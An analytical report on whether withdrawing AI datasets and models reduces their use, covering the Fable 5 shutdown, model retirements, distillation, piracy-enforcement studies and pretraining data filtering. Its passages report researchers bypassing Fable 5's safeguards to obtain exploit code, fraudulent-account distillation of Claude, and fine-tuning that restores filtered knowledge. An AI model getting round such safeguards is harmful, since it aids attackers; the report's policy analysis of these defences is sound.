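Nobody seems to have checked how many of the 1,612 models are available elsewhere. Some makers may have moved a model to a new address, and others may have deleted one that had a fault. The Civitai list comes closer to the full record of removals needed for a reliable estimate, and researchers could use its hashes to search for exact copies. If researchers also recorded how popular each model was before the ban, they could find out whether obscure models really disappear more often, and how much of the original use the surviving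 copies could replace.

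## Hosted models that were switched off, as a comparison

Other people had copies of all the withdrawn datasets and models described so far. If those copies are why recall fails, a provider should be able to end access to a model that nobody else has a copy of. Hosted models are a test of this, because their users never get the weights and so can't run the model after the provider switches it off.

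### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the directive at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly four and a half hours after the directive. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)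 describes this as the first time the US had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

Fable was available to the public for three days, while Microsoft offered WizardLM-2 for only a few hours. Fable also had far more users, since Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". People reposted WizardLM-2 but could not repost Fable, because they had the weights only for WizardLM-2. A slower response or a larger audience can't explain the difference, because Fable had both.

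A provider that can switch a model off may still choose not to. Axios reported that officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and that on a 1 p.m. call they gave the company 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic complied only after the formal order. A provider outside the government's reach could have refused. Still, the government had to compel only one company, whereas recalling a popular open-weight model would mean compelling everyone who had a copy.

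Anthropic could also bring the models back in stages. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked, in more than 99% of cases, the technique that had prompted the order. Every returning user got the filter, whereas someone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep the unrepaired version.

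The shutdown ended use of the models, for 19 days in Fable's case, but its effect on harm is much less clear. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, anyone who wanted this help could have got it elsewhere.

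Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received the Amazon report from the company, also told Axios that the government had overreacted. Officials may have been more worried about undiscovered bypasses, since one told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos. The shutdown would have prevented any harm from such bypasses for 19 days, but there is no way to tell how much, if any.

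### Notice and shutdown in ordinary retirements

Providers routinely retire hosted models. They announce a date, keep the model running until then, and reject requests for it afterwards. Researchers can therefore compare what users do after the announcement with what they do after the shutdown.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes (commits) to software that had relied on retired models or services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found 22,555 made between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down. Developers made 72% of the 3,933 changes after the shutdown date.

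Two people read a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were genuine moves away from a retired model. False matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so correcting for them raised the late share. The corrected estimate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The typical change came 158 days after the announcement and 39 days after the shutdown.

The 82% figure alone does not prove that shutdown caused the changes, because some developers might have moved then anyway. The timing is more convincing. In the week after each of three Claude models shut down, developers made 25 times as many of these changes as in an average week of the previous two months. They had known each shutdown date for about two months, so the obvious explanation is that their software had stopped working.

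Longer notice seems to help, although the results for individual retirements vary widely. The shares below do not include the correction for false matches.

| Model or service | Notice | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

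In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice period was associated with about 60% to 65% lower odds that a change came late. But the only case in that analysis with a full year's notice was the Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. Replacing it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. Across the four retirements with about six months' notice, the share of changes that came late ranged from 59% to 97%.

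A firm shutdown date may also affect when developers leave a model. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers left it at a fairly steady rate, with no rush at either date. Kim could not tell whether Google had phased the model out gradually or the sampled projects depended on it less.

Among the genuine late changes in the checked sample, 40% repaired something that had failed, 45% were planned and mentioned no failure, and 14% tidied up lists of models. If the sample is representative, about a third of all the moves were repairs after a failure.

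The search also missed projects that never changed their code, so it can't show what fraction of all affected developers responded. That gap would be serious in a study of a withdrawn dataset, because the missed projects might still be using the data. It matters less here, because abandoned software that requests a retired model gets an error. Sometimes users don't notice the error. One program for identifying breeds hid it and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

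Researchers who used DukeMTMC-ReID after 2019 were in much the same position as developers during a notice period, except that the researchers had no deadline. The comparison is inexact because a retraction gives people an ethical reason to stop, whereas developers facing a routine retirement lost little by waiting until the last moment. But if most developers wait even when they know their software will break, it is not surprising that many researchers carried on when their files would keep working indefinitely.

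Only 8% of the changes that named a replacement were to a different provider, and most were to a newer model from the same provider. A provider that shuts down a model for safety reasons might therefore be able to move most ordinary customers to a safer successor. The finding is weak evidence about criminals, who are unlikely to publish their code on GitHub.

### Experiments that nobody can rerun

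Effective withdrawal has a downside for science. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, and found that 20,575 used a closed (hosted) model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

By June 2026, 7,067 of these papers, about a third, included at least one model that its provider had shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model from those providers had been shut down, so nobody could rerun that part of the work through an official service. Both numbers have probably risen since. Kim notes that OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several other models for 23 October, and Dong and colleagues found GPT-4 in 6,513 papers.

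The counts are approximate. Only 14% of mentions gave the exact version, and more than a quarter were too vague to match to any dated release. Dong and colleagues therefore regard their totals as lower bounds. When a paper gave only a family name, such as "GPT-4", they used the retirement date for the whole family, which could have misclassified some papers.

They extracted the model names with Gemma 4, one of Google's open-weight models, which was about 95% accurate in a manual check of 100 papers. Anyone who keeps a copy of Gemma 4 can repeat that step even if Google stops distributing it. Surviving copies of withdrawn datasets have a similar benefit, as in the study of bias in LAION-400M.

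Dong and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI models. None of the studies was fully reproduced, and retired models were one of several causes.

Providers could reduce the harm to replication without reopening a model to the public. Anthropic, for example, has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, so it could in principle rerun an old experiment on request. Dong and colleagues also want papers to include a plan for the model's retirement. Authors could publish the model's raw outputs, report results from a named open-weight substitute, or state that exact replication will become impossible. Saved outputs would let readers check the original analysis but not test the model on new inputs.

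### Gemma, both hosted and downloadable

Google ended hosted access to Gemma on AI Studio, a website for trying out models, but people can also download the model's weights. In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained in a letter that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) reported in early November that Google removed the model within hours of her publishing the letter. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* quoted Google's explanation that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions on the site.

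Developers could still download Gemma or reach it through Google's programming interface. In her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. She argued that removing Gemma from AI Studio did "nothing" to stop those applications from producing false accusations. She also said more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but that is almost certainly the number of downloads, many of them repeated or automatic.

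Blackburn was right about the developers. The removal may still have worked for the casual users Google said it was worried about, since they are much less likely to install a model than to open a website. Nobody seems to have measured whether those users gave up, went to another site that offered Gemma, or asked a different model the same questions.

Blackburn also told Google to "shut your AI models down completely until you can control them". Google could have done that with Gemini, its main hosted model. It could also have closed its own services and download pages for Gemma, but copies already downloaded would have kept working.

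### Stolen weights and saved outputs

A provider can end all access to a hosted model only while it controls every copy of the weights, so recall depends on the provider's security. Someone who stole the weights could still run the model privately after the service shut down, or post the weights as a torrent, as someone did with LLaMA's.

Outputs are harder to protect, because every user receives them. Glint Research's *Claude Code traces preview* offers logs of Fable 5 sessions that the group collected "before it was taken away". These logs soon spread as withdrawn datasets do. CompactAI wrote in *Glint Research*, on the page of another user's copy, that the copy had the same hash and the same 4,665 rows as the original, and mentioned "a bunch of other copies floating around". The group wanted the copy credited or deleted, but had decided not to file a copyright complaint for the moment.

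People can also use saved outputs to train another model, a process called distillation that companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. *Qwable v1* (lordx64, 2026) offers a downloadable model with 36 billion weights, trained partly on Fable 5 outputs. The page dates from 14 June, two days after the shutdown. Anthropic cannot switch off this derivative, but it is a very imperfect substitute for Fable. A few thousand logged exchanges could teach a smaller model some of Fable's habits, but are unlikely to give it most of Fable's abilities.

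Larger distillation operations are more worrying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, makes similar accusations against six companies, including those three. If the companies publish the weights of models trained on such exchanges, some of a hosted model's abilities end up in files that nobody can recall.

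Providers can limit this while a model is still running. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected in this way by around 90% to 99%. For a campaign of 16 million exchanges, a 90% cut would leave 1.6 million and a 99% cut would leave 160,000. Even the smaller figure is more than 30 times the number of rows in Glint Research's dataset. The new defences also don't affect outputs that companies had already saved.

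## Which partial measures reduced use

A provider can switch off a hosted model, but anyone who wants to reduce the use of released files has only partial measures, such as closing a website or deleting some copies. The best comparisons of use before and after such measures concern pirated films, because market-research companies already record which sites thousands of volunteers visit, and police and courts have closed or blocked popular pirate sites on known dates.

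### Deleting the files

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a site where people store large files and share links to them. It held 25 million gigabytes of data, much of it pirated films, and carried about 4% of the world's internet traffic. The US Justice Department seized its servers on 19 January 2012, and within three days users could no longer reach any of the files.

In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) studied legal sales after Megaupload was shut down. Every country lost access at once, so there was no unaffected control group. They therefore compared 12 countries where the site's popularity had differed. In December 2011, its visitors amounted to about 17% of internet users in Spain but under 2% in the United States. If the shutdown pushed people towards legal shops, sales should have risen more in countries like Spain.

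After Megaupload was shut down, weekly digital film sales rose by about 2.5% to 3.3% for each extra percentage point of a country's internet users who had visited the site. Across the 12 countries studied, three studios earned an estimated 6.5% to 8.5% more from digital sales and rentals over the next 18 weeks than they would have otherwise, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading. Danaher and Smith repeated the analysis for the following winter, when there was no shutdown, and found no similar pattern.

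The gain was small relative to the number of people who lost the site. Megaupload had a total of about 24 million visitors in these countries in December, and the studios sold or rented an extra 53,500 to 66,400 films a week, or roughly one extra film a month for every hundred visitors. The count excludes DVDs, cinema tickets and other studios' films, but most visitors probably did something else, such as finding another pirate site or watching less. Danaher and Smith measured sales, not piracy, so their results don't show which.

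Some of the effect may also have come from other cyberlockers, several of which restricted file sharing after the arrests. Cinemas may not have gained. Tom's Hardware's *Research* describes a study of 1,344 films in 49 countries in which box-office revenue fell after the shutdown, though the drop was not always statistically significant. Revenue for blockbusters rose.

### Deleting only the links

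On 8 June 2011, German police closed kino.to, an index of at least 1.3 million links to films and television episodes. Nearly all the files were on other companies' servers and stayed there after the closure.

Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, tracked the browsing of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK throughout 2011. People outside Germany almost never visited kino.to, so their browsing suggests how German piracy would have changed if the site had stayed open. This comparison depends on the two groups having followed similar trends before the closure, which they largely did.

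Before kino.to was closed, it had 79% of German visits to pirate streaming sites. After the closure, its former users cut their visits to pirate sites by only 27%, and visits across the whole German sample fell by 4.5%. Most of the drop came in the first five weeks. By the end of the year, total visits to pirate sites had almost returned to their old level, though visits by former kino.to users stayed slightly below theirs. Aguiar and colleagues found no overall rise in legal viewing.

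Former users who already knew other pirate sites increased their visits to them the most. The market was also harder to disrupt afterwards because it was split about equally among an existing rival, a newcomer called kinoX.to and a group of 17 smaller sites. Closing any one of them would have affected far fewer people.

In Brazil, closing an index of links had a better result. Police shut MegafilmesHD, the country's most visited pirate site, in November 2015, again without removing the films. In *From Bootleg to Binge*, Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) tracked 2,557 Brazilians for three months before and three months after the closure, comparing heavy users of the site with light users and people who had never visited it. The closure raised affected users' visits to similar pirate sites by 20%, but also raised their visits to Netflix by 6% and the time they spent there by 11%.

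A likely reason for the difference is that Brazilians in 2015 could subscribe to Netflix, while Germans in 2011 had no comparable service. If so, the effect of removing something depends partly on what else people can get.

### Blocking one site or many

When a court orders internet providers to block a site, the site and its files stay online, and customers can get round the block with a VPN, a service that makes them appear to be in another country. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking in the UK by comparing heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports a replication in India and Brazil that used similar methods.

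| Place and date | Sites blocked | Visits to legal film services | Visits to unblocked pirate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | No lasting rise | Rose for torrent sites |
| UK, November 2013 | 19 | Up 8% | Fell for cyberlockers; no clear change for torrent sites |
| UK, November 2014 | 53 | Up 7% to 12% | Fell |
| India, December 2019 | 380 | Up 8.1% | No significant rise |
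| India, September 2020 | 173 | Up 3.1% | No significant rise |
| Brazil, July 2021 | 174 | Up 5.2% | Rose |

In each round of UK blocking, visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80% to 90% or more. After the block on The Pirate Bay, people moved to other torrent sites and, in small numbers, to VPNs. After the larger rounds, more people turned to services like Netflix.

Danaher and colleagues think the larger rounds worked because finding and learning to use yet another pirate site had become too much trouble. The 2013 results offer some support for this. Many of the blocked sites indexed files on cyberlockers, and visits to cyberlockers fell, but visits to unblocked torrent sites did not. If the cause had been fear of the law, both should have fallen.

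However, the UK results are not a clean comparison of blocking one site with blocking many. Netflix had launched there only four months before the first block, so displaced users had fewer legal options in 2012 than in 2013 or 2014. The single closure in Brazil sent people to Netflix, which also suggests that the number of sites isn't all that matters. Visits to unblocked pirate sites were already falling slightly faster among heavy users before the 2014 block, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about how much of the fall in those visits the block caused.

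Speed may matter too, but the evidence is weaker. In *When Does Website Blocking Actually Work?*, Herps, Watters and colleagues (2025) compared four countries that blocked pirate sites with two that mostly did not, from 2020 to 2022. In Indonesia, which often blocked sites within 24 hours, pirate sites averaged 0.76% of traffic to the 10,000 most popular sites. In Thailand, which mostly did not block them, they averaged 3.57%. But piracy levels in these countries may have differed for years, and the comparison doesn't measure how they changed after a block. Speed also doesn't explain why Singapore, where a blocking order could take months, had less piracy than Malaysia, where one took 48 hours.

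Fast blocking can block the wrong sites. Italy's Piracy Shield requires internet providers to block access within 30 minutes of an order. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues found that it had disrupted hundreds of legitimate websites unrelated to streaming, because it blocked IP addresses that several sites may share.

### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these results cover a few months. Advanced Television's *Study* (2020) notes that the UK researchers looked at only the three months after each round, so they could not tell how long the change lasted. Brett Danaher told TorrentFreak that longer studies are difficult because the number of volunteers a company can track without a break falls quickly as the period grows.

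Most of the effects faded in the studies with longer records. Visits to pirate sites began to recover about five weeks after kino.to closed, and *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, an earlier version of that study, called the declines "significant but short-lived". TorrentFreak mentions an Italian study of more than two dozen sites that also found a relapse. The main exception is Megaupload, where the gain lasted at least 18 weeks and the authorities removed the files themselves.

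Over several years, the supply of legal films may matter more than any site closure. Quintais and Poort (2019) argue in *The Decline of Online Piracy* that markets, not enforcement, have reduced piracy.

The funding is another reason for some caution. The research centre at Carnegie Mellon University behind the UK, Indian and Brazilian studies has in recent years received gifts of about $1 million annually from the Motion Picture Association, a film-industry group that campaigns for site blocking. Danaher says the centre guarantees him the right to publish whatever he finds, and the finding that the Pirate Bay block failed was not what the industry wanted. Still, more replications by people without this connection would be useful.

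### What carries over to AI artifacts

Film viewers keep wanting new films, so closing a site interrupts its existing users, much as retiring a hosted model does. A researcher needs to download a dataset only once. Taking a dataset or downloadable model offline therefore mainly affects people who don't have it yet and software that fetches a new copy each time it runs. The film results are probably a better guide to how many newcomers a withdrawal will discourage than to how many existing users will stop.

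Partial measures also depend on legal substitutes, such as Netflix for people who pirate films. Many users of AI artifacts have a substitute. Someone who needs captioned pictures can use Re-LAION-5B instead of LAION-5B, and someone who needs a language model can choose from many. But a person who wants an image generator to make abuse images has no lawful alternative, so a partial measure can only slow that person down or exhaust their patience.

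The film studies also measure averages over large groups of mostly casual users. A film studio cares about the average because each lost sale costs it a little. The average is much less informative about dangerous data, where one determined user may be enough to cause the harm.

These studies give some evidence about who keeps using pirate sites. In Brazil, men, city dwellers and people in professional jobs were the most likely to move to other pirate sites. In the UK, the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay made about 80 visits a month to other torrent sites before the block and 103 afterwards, while most groups of lighter users visited those sites less. The increase replaced only about a tenth of the heaviest users' roughly 220 lost visits to The Pirate Bay, although the data may miss some visits through proxies. The later rounds of blocking also moved heavy users towards legal services. So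 heavy users can be discouraged, at least when what they want is also for sale. None of the studies included people who wanted the files in order to hurt someone.

Some lessons from dataset retractions should still apply to models. Deleting hosted copies of a model will probably reduce use more than hiding links to them in search results, because every link to a deleted file stops working. Removing several popular copies at once should also work better than removing one and leaving its users to find the next. Measures are likely to have more effect if they are taken before people learn where the mirrors are.

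### Removing a dataset from a software library

For a teaching dataset, the closest equivalent to closing a site is removing the data from the software students use. scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library for Python, used to include the Boston housing data, a small table that tutorials had long used to teach house-price prediction. One column is a formula based on the proportion of Black residents in each area, and the researchers who devised the formula assumed that segregation could raise prices. The library's maintainers announced in 2021 that they would drop the dataset and did so in version 1.2, at the end of 2022.

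Old code that loads the Boston data through scikit-learn now stops with an error message. The message explains the ethical objection to the dataset and suggests two other housing datasets. It also explains how to get the original data from its source, for anyone who wants to teach or study the ethical problem.

Unlike most retraction notices, this warning reaches existing users, because it appears when anyone who has upgraded the library runs an old tutorial. Following its advice is easier than ignoring it, so many beginners presumably do. But the maintainers' decision doesn't show that use fell, and there appears to be no published count of use before and after it. People can also keep using the dataset by staying on an older version of the library or loading the table from a file.

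Researchers could make such a count fairly easily by searching public code for new projects that load the Boston data by any route, before and after its removal from scikit-learn. They could compare the trend with that of the diabetes dataset, another small teaching table that stayed in the library. The California housing data would be a poor control because the error message recommends it, so some of its growth would come from people switching from the Boston data.

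### Warning labels and conference rules

A label such as the one Papers with Code put on Tiny Images takes almost no effort to add and doesn't stop anyone from studying the data. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that repositories keep a permanent page for every withdrawn dataset, explaining why it was withdrawn and giving instructions to people who still have it. They argue, plausibly, that this would make the dataset's status clear to researchers and reviewers, but they don't measure whether a label changes which datasets people use.

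The best indirect evidence is discouraging, since authors kept citing retracted journal articles that a public index had correctly marked as retracted. Tiny Images would also be a difficult test case, because a later fall in use could be due to its withdrawal or its creators' request that people stop using it, rather than to the label.

A conference can go further because researchers need its approval to publish there. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tells authors not to use datasets that the creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them, and refers to a list of deprecated datasets. Any effect on what authors submit is again an assumption.

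The rule will probably be hard to enforce. A reviewer has to recognise the dataset, which is hard when a paper uses a derivative under another name. Authors may not volunteer the relevant facts. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of 100 papers that introduced datasets involving people, in which only five papers mentioned an ethics review. Researchers could test whether the rule reduces use by comparing how often papers at NeurIPS and at similar conferences without such a rule use the listed datasets, starting several years before the rule took effect.

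Even a perfectly enforced rule would cover only people who want to publish at the venue that sets it. It might also hide some use, if authors kept training on a forbidden dataset but left it out of the paper.

### Clean replacements

A replacement gives people a reason to switch, but they may not do so while the original is still available. Longjohn and colleagues describe a table of customer records from a German bank that researchers have used since 1994 to test credit risk predictions. Its documentation in the UCI repository mixes up the categories of eight variables, including whether a customer owned or rented a home. The statistician Ulrike Groemping traced the original sources and contributed a corrected version in 2019, but the old table has been very widely used.

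That doesn't show how many people ignored the correction, because much of the use came before 2019. A proper test would count papers that used each version in later years. It would also have to account for researchers wanting to compare new results with old ones, as with CIFAR.

LAION-5B was both withdrawn and replaced, and several teams switched to the replacement or cleaned their old copies. Combining the two measures looks more promising than using either alone. The UK blocking results also suggest combining restrictions with a replacement, since people moved to legal services when the illegal route became inconvenient and a good alternative existed.

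### Takedown notices and lawsuits

Danaher and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Reimers on takedown notices for e-books. A company searched for pirated copies, made websites remove them and had search engines drop the links, and legal sales rose. As with Megaupload, the measure removed files as well as links.

Nothing comparable exists for AI artifacts. In response to a notice, GitHub acted against 403 projects connected with Meta's leaked LLaMA model. This is good evidence about availability on one site, but it doesn't show how many people then gave up looking for the model. The e-book result may also be hard to repeat with permissively licensed models, because copyright notices usually can't be used against them.

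Legal action against users can reach copies on private disks. Danaher and colleagues report that threats to sue people who shared music files increased legal sales. Aguiar and colleagues report that new laws in France and Sweden raised digital music sales by about 25%, but the effect diminished after six months. Both results concern ordinary people who could avoid legal trouble by buying a song.

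For AI data, the main evidence on whether lawsuits reduce use is a single case, in which a former Meta researcher deleted Books3 after he was drawn into a lawsuit. The parties dispute why he deleted it. Lawsuits could work well against companies with money and a reputation to lose, but someone who keeps a copy at home is difficult even to identify.

### Does removal draw attention to an artifact?

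Critics of removal often warn of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes it better known. The kino.to study provides some evidence of this. Among people who had never used the site, those who clicked on a news story about its closure then increased their visits to other pirate sites by 35% more than those who didn't. The increase came mainly from stories that named other pirate sites or said that viewers faced no legal risk. Visits appeared to fall among people who clicked on stories describing streaming as illegal, but the result was not statistically significant.

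This group had only 100 people, about 2.4% of those who had never used kino.to. Most of those non-users had not visited any pirate site before, so a 35% rise probably started from a very low level. The 100 people also chose which stories to read, and someone who clicks on a list of alternatives to kino.to may already have been looking for one. Piracy in the German sample fell overall even with their extra visits included, so attention offset only part of the closure's effect.

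An Italian analysis reached the more pessimistic conclusion that blocking makes pirate sites more popular. In TorrentFreak's *Censoring Pirate Sites Is Counterproductive*, a researcher named Clemente reports that blocking increased search-engine traffic to most of the targeted sites, counting the new addresses they moved to. But regular users whose bookmarks have stopped working will search for the new address, which would raise search traffic even if no one new had heard of the site. Comparing the same people's total visits before and after the block would give better evidence.

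The attention objection is strongest for an obscure artifact, because few copies exist to remove and many people could still learn of it. Most potential users of a famous model already know about it. The kino.to result suggests that what people read matters more than the fact of publicity. A host can explain why it removed a dangerous file without naming the places that still offer it. The scikit-learn message points to the original, which is reasonable for a flawed teaching dataset but would be reckless for instructions on making a weapon.

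### How the measures compare

In the table below, the harm from pirated films, books and music is lost sales. A rise in legal sales or viewing is a rough sign that this harm fell. Each grade applies only to the setting in which researchers tested the measure. None of the studies measured harm from an AI artifact.

| Measure | Availability | Use | Harm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
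| Closing a major file host (Megaupload) | Files on that host gone | Piracy not measured | Digital film revenue up 6.5% to 8.5% | Strong for 18 weeks |
| Closing an index of links (kino.to, MegafilmesHD) | Files remained | Down 4.5% in Germany; some switching in Brazil | No overall rise in legal viewing in Germany; Netflix visits up 6% in Brazil | Strong for the first months; results differ by country |
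| Blocking one site (The Pirate Bay) | Files remained | Users moved to other pirate sites | No lasting rise in legal viewing | Moderate |
| Blocking many sites | Files remained | Mixed effect on unblocked pirate sites | Legal viewing up 3% to 12% | Fairly strong for a few months; unknown after that |
| Takedown notices | Copies removed where hosts comply | Not measured for AI artifacts | E-book sales rose | Moderate for e-books; weak for AI |
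| Lawsuits and threats to sue | Can reach private copies | One disputed case for AI data | Music sales rose, at least briefly | Moderate for music; very weak for AI |
| Clean replacement | Original unaffected unless also withdrawn | Some teams switched from LAION-5B; no count | Not measured | Weak |
| Removal from a software library | Original available elsewhere | Fall assumed | Not measured | Weak |
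| Conference rule | Unchanged | Fall assumed | Not measured | Very weak |
| Warning label | Unchanged | Fall assumed; similar labels on journal articles did not stop citations | Not measured | Very weak |

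## Experiments on leaving dangerous data out before release

Site closures, warning labels and takedown notices come after people have copies. The alternative is never to release the dangerous part. A model developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that the weights people download contain little knowledge of it. The producer of a dangerous dataset can decide who may use it before anyone publishes it.

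Many developers already filter training data, but they disclose little about it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content without giving precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and not-safe-for-work content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Controlled experiments, which compare similar models trained with and without the harmful material, are much more informative.

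### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien's team trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological threats out of them. They used harmless expert knowledge of related subjects as a proxy for dangerous information, and measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

The filter could work in two stages. A program first flagged every document that contained two or more technical terms from a list that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 scientific documents. The rest, about 92% of the text collection, passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

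The team compared a model trained on unfiltered data with two trained on filtered data. The strong filter dropped every flagged document without using the classifier, removing 8.4% of documents from pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text) and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. The weak filter was identical in pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5%. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the filtered ones trained on some documents more than once. The team also tried circuit breaking, a method that alters a finished model to disrupt its processing of a chosen subject.

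A model could score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the models with circuit breaking. In a harder format that required judging each answer separately, the filtered models scored about at chance. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

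For an open-weight model, it matters whether further training can restore the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about it. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

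Ten thousand steps still takes little computation. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the price of one such training run at about $50 in a later study of protein models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. O'Brien's team acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think finding suitable text is the bigger obstacle, and point out that the creators of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Truly dangerous text might be even harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

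Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the team both trained a model further and supplied the summary. They argue that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That argument is persuasive for a single passage, but less so when a capable model can find, combine and explain many documents.

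### Larger models and other subjects

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and not competitive even with others of their size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives some reason to expect filtering to work better in larger models. The researchers tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while preserving knowledge of biology. For the largest model, their best filter had the same effect on performance on medical text as cutting the training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, and the effect was smaller in smaller models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance.

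Medicine and advanced biology consist of fairly specific facts, which may be why removing documents works for them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is much less useful against general tendencies, such as producing insults, which a model can learn without precise knowledge. They cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic content were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. Some dangerous abilities are also too useful to remove. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) give the example of coding, which has great legitimate value but can help with cyberattacks.

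### Evo 2 and the viruses its makers left out

Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. Their safety therefore depends mostly on controls over their data, weights and who may use them.

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from all forms of life. Its makers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and then released the weights, code and training data publicly. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the exclusion worked as intended at release. The model predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory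 measurements.

Two teams later tested whether further training on public data could restore what was missing. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found partial recovery. On one prediction task involving a virus the model had never seen, its score rose from about 0.5, no better than guessing, to 0.59. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8. The model also became better at predicting other unseen viral sequences, but its advantage over a comparison model trained further on harmless viruses was not statistically significant.

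Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that recovery was quick for close relatives of the viruses in the new training data and much harder for more distant ones. The correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations rose from 0.03 to 0.16, which is still weak. They also found that the released model already contained some useful signal about viruses, despite the exclusion.

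Restoring the data no longer takes much expertise either. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that someone without a biology background used an AI coding agent to undo Evo 2's data exclusion in a weekend. GovAI still thinks the risk of misuse is most likely low, because other public models already outperform Evo 2 on viruses.

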